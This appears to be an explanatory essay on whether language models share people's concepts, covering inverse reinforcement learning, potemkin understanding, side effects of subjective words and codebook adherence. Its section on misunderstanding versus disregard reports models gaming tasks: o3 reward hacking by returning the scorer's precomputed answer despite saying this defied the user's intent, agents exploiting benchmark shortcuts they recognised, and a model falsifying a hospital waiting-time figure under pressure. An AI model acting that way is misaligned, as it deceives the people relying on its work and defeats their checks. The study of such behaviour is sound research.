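The robot in the workshop is told its goal. A learner can also infer a goal by watching someone, and if their concepts differ, the learner can misjudge what the person values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where an observer infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour.

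In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The standard method makes this assumption in its mathematics. Let ζ be the path the observer sees, R a possible reward function, and T the *transition function*, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action. The observer computes:

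P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(R) is how plausible the reward was before the observer saw anything. To find P(ζ | R), the observer works out how someone who wanted R would act if they planned well using T, then multiplies the probabilities of the steps the person took. This calculation doesn't account for Alice's mistake, because the observer uses the true T, in which the building is open.

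Rane and colleagues add a *construal*, T̃, which is the simplified version of the world that the person plans with. The observer infers the reward and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

"Prefers the bakery and thinks the building is locked" can now compete with "prefers fast food" as an explanation of Alice's path.

They also give an upper limit on how much ignoring the construal can cost. The gap in performance on the true task is at most:

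γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here |R|max is the size of the largest reward, D is the greatest difference between T and T̃ for any state and action, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If |R|max is 1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the factor multiplying D from 90 to 9,900. An upper limit shows only how large the gap could be, so Rane and colleagues used simulations to test whether a gap occurs.

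In the simulations, a person walks through a grid to a pink or a yellow goal. Blocks obstruct the way, but some contain notches that the person can walk through. In the hardest scenario, the person prefers pink but does not realize that notches are passable. They can reach pink without notches in only one of three grids, so they go to yellow in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow. The joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink, because it could explain the two trips to yellow as cases where the person saw no route to pink. When the person understood notches, the two methods performed about equally well.

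Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and preferred pink. The table shows how many participants inferred the preference correctly:

| Walker understands notches? | Preferred goal | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pink | 99% |
| No | Pink | 70% |
| Yes | Yellow | 98% |
| No | Yellow | 98% |

The participants' answers about rewards correlated more strongly with the joint method's answers (0.970) than with the standard method's (0.757), but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can take this possibility into account when told about it, though 30% still got the hardest case wrong. It is weaker evidence that people consider it unprompted.

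The experiments involve no language model, and in them the person lacks a concept, whereas in the workshop the learner does. But the same error can arise when the learner lacks the concept. Suppose a learner's concept of fragility covers only glass and ceramic. If it watches the teacher avoid stacking things on laptops and circuit boards, it might infer that the teacher dislikes flat surfaces.

Joint inference could help such a learner only if the teacher's concept was among the candidates it considered. In the simulations, the researchers wrote the two candidates by hand. Rane and colleagues accept that this would not be enough in real settings, which have countless more features.

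### Misunderstanding and disregard

A robot that puts a toolbox on a laptop may not count the laptop as fragile, or it may count it as fragile and stack the toolbox there anyway because that earns more reward. The teacher sees the same broken laptop in both cases, but only the first supports the view that shared words hide different concepts. A better definition of "fragile" might fix the first case, but it would not help if the robot already counts the laptop as fragile.

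The teacher can check whether the system has misunderstood the word by asking it about the same object when nothing depends on the answer. If it answers that the laptop is not fragile, it has misunderstood "fragile". If it answers that the laptop is fragile but still stacks things on it during the task, the mistake has another cause.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a test of this kind on moral judgements. In one scenario, Dana has to report a hospital's average emergency waiting time of 38 minutes. The hospital will get a bonus if the figure is below 30, and her job depends on it. In one call the model judges what Dana should do, and in a separate call it acts as Dana. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that she should enter 38, but when acting as Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

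Across all the screened scenarios, the model took the action it had judged wrong one time in five, more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure. The model reasoned in writing before judging but had to act by giving a single letter, which may explain part of this rate. It can't easily explain the difference between the two sets of scenarios, since both used the same formats. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed a gap between judgement and action. The test detected no gap in Tulu 3, which a different developer trained from the same Llama weights, so later training can determine whether a model acts on its own judgement.

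Clarifying the request can also tell the two faults apart, because it should help a learner that has misunderstood. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes relevant tests of OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a calculation, but it wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already computed. When METR asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

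On a different task, o3 planned a hack in 80% of 20 runs. According to figures Rogero reproduces, the rate stayed at 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat" and rose to 95% when it asked for methods the designer likely intended. With so few runs, the rise means little, but if o3 had simply misunderstood the task, these instructions should have made hacking much rarer. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said when asked that its hacks fit the user's intentions. Those may be real misunderstandings, although a model's answers about its own conduct are not always accurate.

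Some of the other evidence that models disregard rules, rather than misunderstand them, is less decisive. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that a model which repeats a hack is probably exploiting it deliberately, but a model that misunderstood the rules could also break them repeatedly. The paper also presents reasoning traces in which a model states a rule and then plans to break it, and these are better evidence.

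*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examines a model's internal states instead. A classifier that read the internal states of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, with a score of 98.2%, but the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. These are different measures, so the difference between them isn't the size of the gap. The classifier's success shows that the internal states contained the information, but not that the model could use it when answering.

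A learner can also fail a test despite having the concept it tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the distinction in cognitive science between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, how that capacity is expressed on a particular occasion. For example, a child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question.

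*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on conversations with users at risk of suicide or self-harm. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for connecting the user to help. In most of these conversations, the model still offered some route to human help. The omissions could have several causes. The models evidently recognized the crisis, but the score doesn't show whether they knew the missing step was necessary.

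Reward code needs a separate check, because the code a model writes can be inconsistent with its answers. If someone asks the model whether a laptop is fragile, it may answer yes, while its code, which checks only materials, returns no. The robot trained on that code never had access to the model's answer, so the failure lies in how the model defined "fragile" in the code.

### The reply that better models will close the gap

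Defenders of language models can accept that the extensions differ but expect the difference to shrink. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) gives some support for that expectation. Models with larger internal representations, longer context lengths and training to follow instructions organized concepts more as people do, and the pattern held for 213 emotion words such as "dread" and "love".

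*The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares the kinds of properties that people and models list for abstract concepts, is less encouraging. All 21 models matched people far less closely than people matched one another, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. But two speakers can associate different properties with a word and still apply it to the same cases, so neither paper directly measures whether people and models use words for the same things.

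Even a small region of disagreement can matter if the robot tends to select objects from it. Suppose a better model writes a test that identifies 32 of the 35 fragile objects in the workshop. Agreement rises from 70% to 97%, the same as in the kitchen. If the three missed objects are flat, the robot now has 15 flat objects to choose from, 12 sturdy and 3 fragile. If it uses them all, a fifth of its stacks are forbidden. That is much lower than the earlier share of 70%, but still far above the 3% rate of disagreement. The remaining mistakes are also harder to find by checking objects at random.

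Better understanding also doesn't stop models from disregarding what people want. In the runs that both judges classified as exploiting a shortcut, Prasad and colleagues found signs that six of the seven agents recognized the problem at least 88% of the time. Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate of exploitation only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Rogero reports that more capable models exploit shortcuts more often on some benchmarks and less often on another.

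## Whether a model that can define a word applies it as people do

The workshop robot was imaginary, so it can't show how often real models apply a word to different cases than people do. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested this by asking models to define concepts and then use them. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025), Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt added words such as "enthusiastic" to a model's instructions and checked what else changed in its writing.

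### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

An examiner can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few are enough to test people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake.

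Their framework makes this argument precise. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have. A *keystone* is a minimal set S of questions with this property:

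If f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, a person who answers every question in S correctly must have the right concept.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some expect a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, and others accept any poem with three lines. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then a keystone question, because both groups would say yes, so anyone who says no has the correct interpretation.

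Suppose a model accepts 5-7-5 poems and also any three-line poem about nature. It passes the exam because it rejects the poem about the train, but it then wrongly accepts a 4-6-4 poem about frogs. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake Potemkin villages, and they call the poem about frogs a *potemkin*. It is a case of hidden misgeneralization in which people have checked only the exam questions.

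The exam fails here because the model's interpretation lies outside F_h. Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. They would also be valid if F_l were a subset of F_h, since the exam only has to rule out mistakes that a model can make.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. The puzzle concerns someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Those answers therefore don't determine whether 68 plus 57 should be 125 or 5. Barman and colleagues infer that success on a finite test, even one with unfamiliar examples, does not establish which rule a model has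 learned.

The puzzle applies equally to people, but exams work reasonably well for them because no pupil learns quus, so examiners don't need to test for it. Kripke's own answer was that a community keeps correcting its members, but Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark only compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgements. Their addition experiment also gives a reason to take the puzzle seriously for models, because the models they tested were almost always right on numbers of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones.

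### Thirty-two concepts

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined each concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2%.

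The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- In *classification*, a model decides whether an example is an instance of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- In *generation*, it produces an instance that meets extra conditions. For a literary technique, it might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
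- In *editing*, it changes an example so that the concept applies or stops applying, for instance by completing a haiku with missing words.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. For classification, the published figure is twice that share. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues calculate 2 × (1 − accuracy), which makes 1 the score for guessing. Their overall figure of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of examples, not 55%. The generation and editing figures are ordinary error rates. The table gives both versions for classification:

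| Model | Classification, as published | Classification, errors | Generation, errors | Editing, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
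| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

These results suggest that a teacher cannot check a model's concept by asking for a definition. The models defined nearly every concept correctly, so a correct definition gave little indication of which ones they would apply well.

A single definition may be too easy a test, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated stricter keystones, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. They then counted a concept as understood if the model got ten further questions right. The stricter keystones helped only modestly. But ten correct answers is a demanding standard. A model that was right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time if its errors were independent.

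### Hard concepts and hard tasks

The overall rates hide large differences between subjects. These are simple averages of the error rates of the seven models:

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models did better than elsewhere at recognizing examples and much worse at producing them. If the concepts were the only problem, recognition should have suffered too, so the tasks themselves probably explain part of the difference.

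Take the *mixed strategy Nash equilibrium*, in which players choose their actions at random with certain probabilities and nobody can gain by changing theirs. A model might have to invent a game in which Player 1 chooses the first action with probability 0.3. For this to be an equilibrium, Player 2 must expect the same payoff from both of their own actions. Let Player 2's payoffs be a and b when Player 1 chooses the first action, and c and d when Player 1 chooses the second. Then:

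0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d

The payoffs a = 8, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 5 work, since both sides equal 3.8. The model must also choose payoffs for Player 1 that make Player 1 indifferent. A student who understood the concept perfectly could still make an arithmetic mistake, especially without paper.

The generation results also come from small samples. Each model produced one response per concept, so Gemini's 100% failure rate in game theory is based on at most nine games. Editing has more data, but 630 of its 791 graded responses concern game theory, so the overall figure of 40% mostly describes that subject.

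Classification is the closest of the three tasks to comparing extensions, because the model only has to label whether a word applies. Its error rate of about a quarter is therefore the most relevant figure for a teacher. But for psychological biases, an "error" is a disagreement with the majority of three psychologists about a stranger's Reddit post, and it counts the same whether they were unanimous or split two to one.

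### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model that misclassifies examples might have a stable concept that differs from the teacher's, or no stable concept at all. To try to distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce five instances and five non-instances of every concept, then asked it in a new query whether the concept applied to each of its own examples.

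The resulting score, *incoherence*, is again doubled so that 1 corresponds to guessing. The average across nine models was 0.22, meaning they contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored worst, at 0.64, and o3-mini best, at 0.03. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, so its verdicts on its own examples were no better than guessing.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test and a more general correction for chance. If C is the share of cases in which a model's evaluation agrees with what it generated, and p is the agreement expected by chance, the adjusted consistency is:

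(C − p) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.5, this equals 1 minus the incoherence score, so GPT-4o's adjusted consistency would be 0.36.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins arise partly from incoherence. This explanation fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet well but fits DeepSeek-R1 poorly. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with itself about 2% of the time and with the human labels about 23.5%. We would expect this pattern from a model whose concept is stable but covers different cases than people's does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model asked for a slant rhyme can pick an obvious one, while the researchers' examples may include harder cases. But the results show that a model can pass a self-consistency test and still disagree with people.

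The automated procedure extends self-grading and needs no specially written benchmark. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then grades the answers in separate queries, and any grade that differs from what it should be counts as a potemkin. About 31% of the grades were wrong or inconsistent, which gives an average score of 0.62 after doubling.

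In one example, a Claude model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but rejected this answer when grading it.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the measured rate as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. They reason that when a model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the grade is mistaken, and either mistake indicates a misunderstanding. The procedure misses wrong answers that the model marks correct, so the true rate can only be higher.

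The argument depends on every mismatch coming from a misunderstood concept. A mismatch could also come from careless arithmetic or a failed attempt to plant an error in a good answer. The grader had instructions to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including its reasoning, so a strict grader might reject a sound answer over a minor flaw. The bound also applies to the undoubled figure of 31%.

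The two scores also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-worst incoherence score and the best score on the automated procedure, while Gemini had a good incoherence score and the worst score on the procedure. The two scores can't both be good measures of a single quality called understanding.

### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues describe potemkins as patterns of answers that no human would give. They give examples of failures that they thought a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not test people on the same tasks. In one example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, writes a verse that doesn't follow it, and then correctly answers that the words don't rhyme. The example is convincing, but it can't show how people would score on average.

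A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, gives the lack of a human baseline as one of its main criticisms. It argues that students memorize definitions and pass exams without being able to apply them, so a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people. The post also objects to the use of Reddit posts and calls the doubled scores confusing. But its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, and regards the results as some evidence that models generalize badly. Mancoridis and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

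The post's correction for the scaling is wrong because it also halves the generation and editing rates, which were never doubled. GPT-4o's rate of 0.78 for generating games is seven failures out of nine.

A fair human baseline would also need to test people and models under the same conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants often receive instructions and practice trials while models get neither, and warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet. The benchmark has a similar mismatch, because the psychologists who labelled the Reddit posts saw a definition of each bias next to the post, while the question Mancoridis and colleagues quote for the models only names the concept. The definitions may have helped the psychologists, and might help models too.

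The missing human baseline weakens the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways people never do. It matters less to a teacher who wants to know whether a good definition guarantees good labels. These models gave good definitions and then mislabelled about one example in four, which would be a problem for the teacher even if other people made as many mistakes.

### Words that change more than people expect

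A teacher who asks for an "enthusiastic" article can say what they expect, probably more energy and no false statements, even though nobody can write an answer key for the word. Jones and colleagues compared such expectations with a phrase's *operational semantics*, which is how a model's output changes when the phrase appears in its instructions.

Comparing every possible pair of phrases by reading the outputs would take too long, so their method first looks for suspicious pairs inside the model. It builds an *operational thesaurus*, which lists phrases that change the model's output in similar ways. For a phrase w such as "enthusiastic", the steps are:

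1. Give the model a prompt containing the phrase, such as "write an enthusiastic article about cats", and save its output, o_w.
2. Take the same prompt without the phrase, x_∅, and find the numbers that represent one of its words inside the model. These numbers are an *embedding*, e(x_∅).
3. Compute how to nudge the embedding so that the plain prompt becomes more likely to produce the enthusiastic article.
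4. Repeat this for 100 prompts and average the results.

The nudge in the third step is a gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest:

e_op(w) = ∇_{e(x_∅)} log p(o_w | x_∅)

Here p(o_w | x_∅) is the probability that the model would write the enthusiastic article in response to the plain prompt. Two phrases have similar operational semantics if their averaged gradients point in nearly the same direction. Jones and colleagues measure this with *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, they called two phrases similar if this value was at least 0.98 and dissimilar if it was below −0.5.

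Jones and colleagues had used gradients to pick out 1,260 of 27,084 possible pairs of phrases as similar or dissimilar. Three annotators then judged, for each of the 1,260 pairs, whether asking for one quality should also produce more of the other. The researchers recorded an effect as expected or unexpected only if all three agreed. They also built a second version of these expectations by asking a language model to predict what people would say.

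A pair of words is a likely failure when the gradients conflict with what people expect. If the gradients for "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" are similar but people would not expect one to lead to the other, the method flags an *unexpected side effect*. If people expect "thorough" to make a text more detailed but the gradients for the two words point in opposite directions, it flags an *inadequate update*.

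Finally, the researchers tested whether the flagged pairs predicted the model's behaviour. For each pair, the model responded to 100 prompts with and without the phrase, and GPT-4 Turbo judged which version had more of the other quality. The *success rate* is how often the predicted change occurred, so a high rate means the model often changed in ways users would not expect. A baseline ignored the gradients and sampled pairs whose effect people, or the language model standing in for them, would find unexpected.

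There were two tasks. In editing, the model rewrote its own answers to ethical questions, and in writing, it produced articles, memos and similar pieces. The table shows the results for unexpected side effects in Llama 3 8B, usually from 30 pairs per row:

| Task and source of expectations | Flagged pairs that succeeded at least 90% of the time | Same for baseline | Average success, flagged pairs | Average success, baseline |
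|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, people | 57% | 7% | 86% | 43% |
| Editing, language model | 23% | 0% | 63% | 32% |
| Writing, people | 57% | 10% | 80% | 48% |
| Writing, language model | 40% | 7% | 67% | 37% |

The paper's introduction highlights the comparison of 23% with 0% and attributes it to the writing task, but the detailed results show that it comes from editing and that a language model supplied the expectations. The figures based on real annotators are considerably higher.

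In the writing task, Llama 3 produced more dishonest text 97% of the time when asked for "enthusiastic" text, and more harmful text 95% of the time when asked for "playful" text. In the editing task, when asked to make answers "humorous", it made them more demeaning every time. Mistral 7B Instruct, the other model tested, produced more disrespectful text 98% of the time when asked to be "witty".

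These percentages come from comparing two texts at a time, so 97% means that the judge almost always rated the enthusiastic article more dishonest than the plain one, though the difference may have been slight. It doesn't mean that 97% of the enthusiastic articles were dishonest. The results also don't show how often words in general have side effects, because Jones and colleagues chose their thresholds to find extreme cases.

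Inadequate updates were less common, and predictions about them succeeded less often. Jones and colleagues say that either such failures are rarer or their method produces more false alarms for them. For these two models, the clearest mismatches came from words that added something unwanted.

### Mistakes or ordinary implications?

The results depend heavily on GPT-4, which judged what counted as more dishonest or demeaning. Jones and colleagues compared its judgments with those of people on 200 examples. GPT-4 was only slightly worse than an individual annotator at predicting the majority view. The three annotators disagreed among themselves on a quarter of the examples, and when they all agreed, GPT-4 agreed with them 97% of the time. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a typical annotator.

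A reliable judge still can't settle whether the model misunderstood the word. People convey more than the literal meaning of their words, which is the subject of *pragmatics*. Enthusiastic writers often exaggerate, so a judge might also find a person's enthusiastic article less honest than their sober one. Jones and colleagues set this question aside and measure only whether models do what people expect.

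The editing task probably encouraged some of the side effects. The model was told to make its answers fit each phrase as fully as possible. The answers concerned serious questions, such as whether athletes may use drugs their sport has not yet banned, so almost any joke added to them could seem demeaning to someone. The annotators judged pairs of phrases without seeing these answers.

Some examples from the writing task are worse than others. One enthusiastic article announced, as a new finding, that the James Webb Space Telescope had detected water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, a possible sign of life. The passage printed beside it, from the plain article, made no such claim. A teacher who asked for enthusiasm would have good reason to object. But the evidence that "playful" made an article on wildlife photography more unpleasant is a passage that jokes about photographers sneaking up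 on animals like ninjas, which many people would accept as playful.

Giving human writers the same instructions would help separate these cases. If their enthusiastic articles also seemed less honest to the judge, the gap would be between what people predict about a word and how they use it. If only the model's articles seemed less honest, that would be much better evidence that its concept differs from people's.

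Even an ordinary implication can cause trouble in training. In *Constitutional AI*, a method developed by Anthropic, a model edits its own answers to follow written principles and then trains on the edits. Jones and colleagues took 27 of their phrases from Anthropic's published principles, including the "value of freedom". When Mistral edited its answers to promote that value, the answers became more manipulative 85% of the time. Training on such edits could reinforce the manipulation, and an AI judge that checked only for the value of freedom might not flag it.

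### How much the results say about newer models

Mancoridis and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and early 2025. Jones and colleagues used older and much smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All of these models are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

Studies of language models often test models that are weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and placed the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of evaluation. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones grew by about 4 points a year.

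The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not report when they ran their tests. Among the 746 that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. But papers also tend to claim too much. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Mancoridis and colleagues name all their models in the body of their paper, but their abstract describes potemkins as "ubiquitous across models, tasks, and domains".

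Gringras and Salahshoor point out that an old result is not necessarily wrong, but they did not rerun any evaluations to see which findings still hold. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Potemkin benchmark on the leading models of 2026, so its error rates should not be applied to them.

The original data give some idea of what a rerun might find. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, had a 9% error rate in classifying game theory examples, compared with about 24% for DeepSeek-V3, which does less of this reasoning. However, R1 made more errors than V3 with psychological biases, and its overall error rate for editing was 52%, compared with V3's 36%. Reasoning seems to help most where a calculation settles the answer, which is not the case with "fragile" or "tidy".

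*PotARCin* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on newer models. It tested Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, where a model must work out a rule for changing coloured grids. The researchers checked whether a program expressing each model's stated rule agreed with the model's answers on other tasks. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the program agreed with 88% to 94% of the model's classifications and 75% to 87% of the grids it produced. On a second set of puzzles, agreement across all the tasks ranged from 30% to 68%.

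A low figure doesn't always mean that a model ignored a good rule, because the rule it stated may have been wrong. *PotARCin* found that between 25% and 62% of the incorrect grids for ARC-AGI-1 matched the model's stated rule, depending on the model and task, which means the model had followed a wrong rule. The remaining incorrect grids departed from the stated rule. Both kinds of failure persist in models from 2026, at least on puzzles, where the rules are exact and unrelated to the everyday words a teacher would use.

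## Whether a model follows the teacher's definition or its own

The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, classifies rallies in support of a person or an issue as protests, but CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events in news reports, does not. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, use this example to explain a problem with asking a language model to find protests. The model already has some concept of a protest from its training, and no single concept can match both definitions.

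Social scientists write a *codebook* to define each category and give rules for difficult cases. Human annotators, or increasingly language models, then use it to label thousands of texts. Codebooks are a good test of whether an explanation can override a concept the learner already has, because a researcher can change a definition, keep the texts the same and see whether the labels change. *Definition adherence* is how often a model's output follows the definition in its instructions rather than the model's prior association with the word.

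### What a definition leaves out

In a later paper, Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compare four real codebooks. Besides the two above, they include ACE, a programme for extracting information from text, and ACLED, a widely used dataset on violence and protest:

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "A large number" of people | Three people | One person, by implication | None |
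| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | In a "riot" subclass | Included |
| Support for a policy | Not mentioned | Excluded | Counts as diplomatic cooperation | Has its own label, "rally" |
| Labour strikes | Included | Excluded | In a subclass of protest | Not coded, for lack of resources |

These definitions suit different purposes, so none is more accurate than the others. But the correct label for a report of angry young people smashing shop windows depends on which definition the researcher is using.

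Human annotators help expose gaps in a codebook. During trial rounds they ask questions, such as whether a strike counts as a protest, and the researcher has to write down an answer. A model will produce plausible labels from the word "protest" alone, without asking anything.

Halterman and Keith distinguish gaps in the codebook (*conceptualization errors*) from mistakes in applying it (*operationalization errors*). A common statistical correction fixes only the mistakes. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of N articles report a protest. The model labels all of them, and experts label a random sample of n. The corrected estimate is:

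(1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xⱼ) − Yⱼ]

Here f(X) is the model's label for article X, Y is the expert's label, and both are 1 for a protest and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers all the articles. The second covers the sample and measures how much the model overcounts there.

Now suppose the researcher cares only about peaceful protests, which appear in 20% of the articles, but the codebook doesn't mention violence. The experts count violent protests too, which brings the total to 30%. A model that always agrees with the experts will also report 30%, and the correction will be zero. In simulations, Halterman and Keith found that more accurate models made such estimates more precise but did not remove the bias.

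The teacher can fix this by adding a sentence about violence to the codebook, provided the model then follows it.

### Elephants and swapped names

The 2024 paper tested whether small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, follow codebooks. It used the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook, the BFRS codebook on political violence in Pakistan, and a third that sorts sentences from party manifestos by policy.

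Four of Halterman and Keith's seven tests need no human labels. They check whether a model returns only labels from the codebook, whether it can name the category from a definition copied from the codebook, whether it can do the same for the codebook's examples, and whether its answers stay the same when the categories are reordered. Three of the four models did well on everything except order, which affected all of them. But matching a copied definition to its label is easy and doesn't show that a model can apply the definition to a new text.

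The other three tests come closer to measuring definition adherence. The researchers ran them on the Pakistani data with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

- In the *exclusion* test, they added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added "And we also support elephants" to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, it must answer correctly with both, with either one and with neither.
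- In the *generic label* test, they replaced names such as RIOT with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on.
- In the *swapped label* test, they attached the names to different definitions.

Both models did poorly on the exclusion test, and both did worse with generic or swapped names than with the originals. Halterman and Keith conclude that the models were relying on the names. But a model can also fail the exclusion test by misclassifying the unaltered document, and these models often did, with F1 scores of only 0.53 and 0.57 out of 1 on this dataset.

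The problem is clearer in individual answers. Mistral-7B put a sentence supporting education funding in the category for expanding welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. Another text fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration, but the model labelled it a rally, apparently because the word "rally" appeared in the article's first sentence.

Halterman and Keith then trained the models on human-labelled examples. Mistral-7B's F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.82 on the Pakistani data, from 0.65 to 0.72 on the protest data, and from 0.15 to 0.38 on the manifestos. But every training example for a dataset contained the same codebook, so a model could improve by learning which kinds of text get which labels, without using the definitions.

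### Moving definitions between labels

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities with an audit on the same three datasets. In an ordinary test, a model that follows the definition of RALLY and a model that relies on the word "rally" will usually give the same answer. The audit moves every definition to another label so that their answers differ.

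Let ℓⱼ be the label of category j and dⱼ its definition. The altered codebook pairs each dⱼ with another category's label, ℓ_π(j), where π is a permutation with π(j) ≠ j for every j. For example, the definition of a rally might appear under the label MARCH. If human coders put a text in category j, a model that follows the altered codebook should answer ℓ_π(j), and a model that keeps to the original meanings should answer ℓⱼ.

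The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over ten rearrangements with 1,000 documents per dataset. The last column, added for comparison, shows how often a random choice among the labels would match the supplied definition:

| Dataset | Follows supplied definition | Matches original label | Another label | No valid label | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
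| Violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

The model matched the original label more often than the supplied definition on all three datasets, and it followed the definition about as often as random guessing would.

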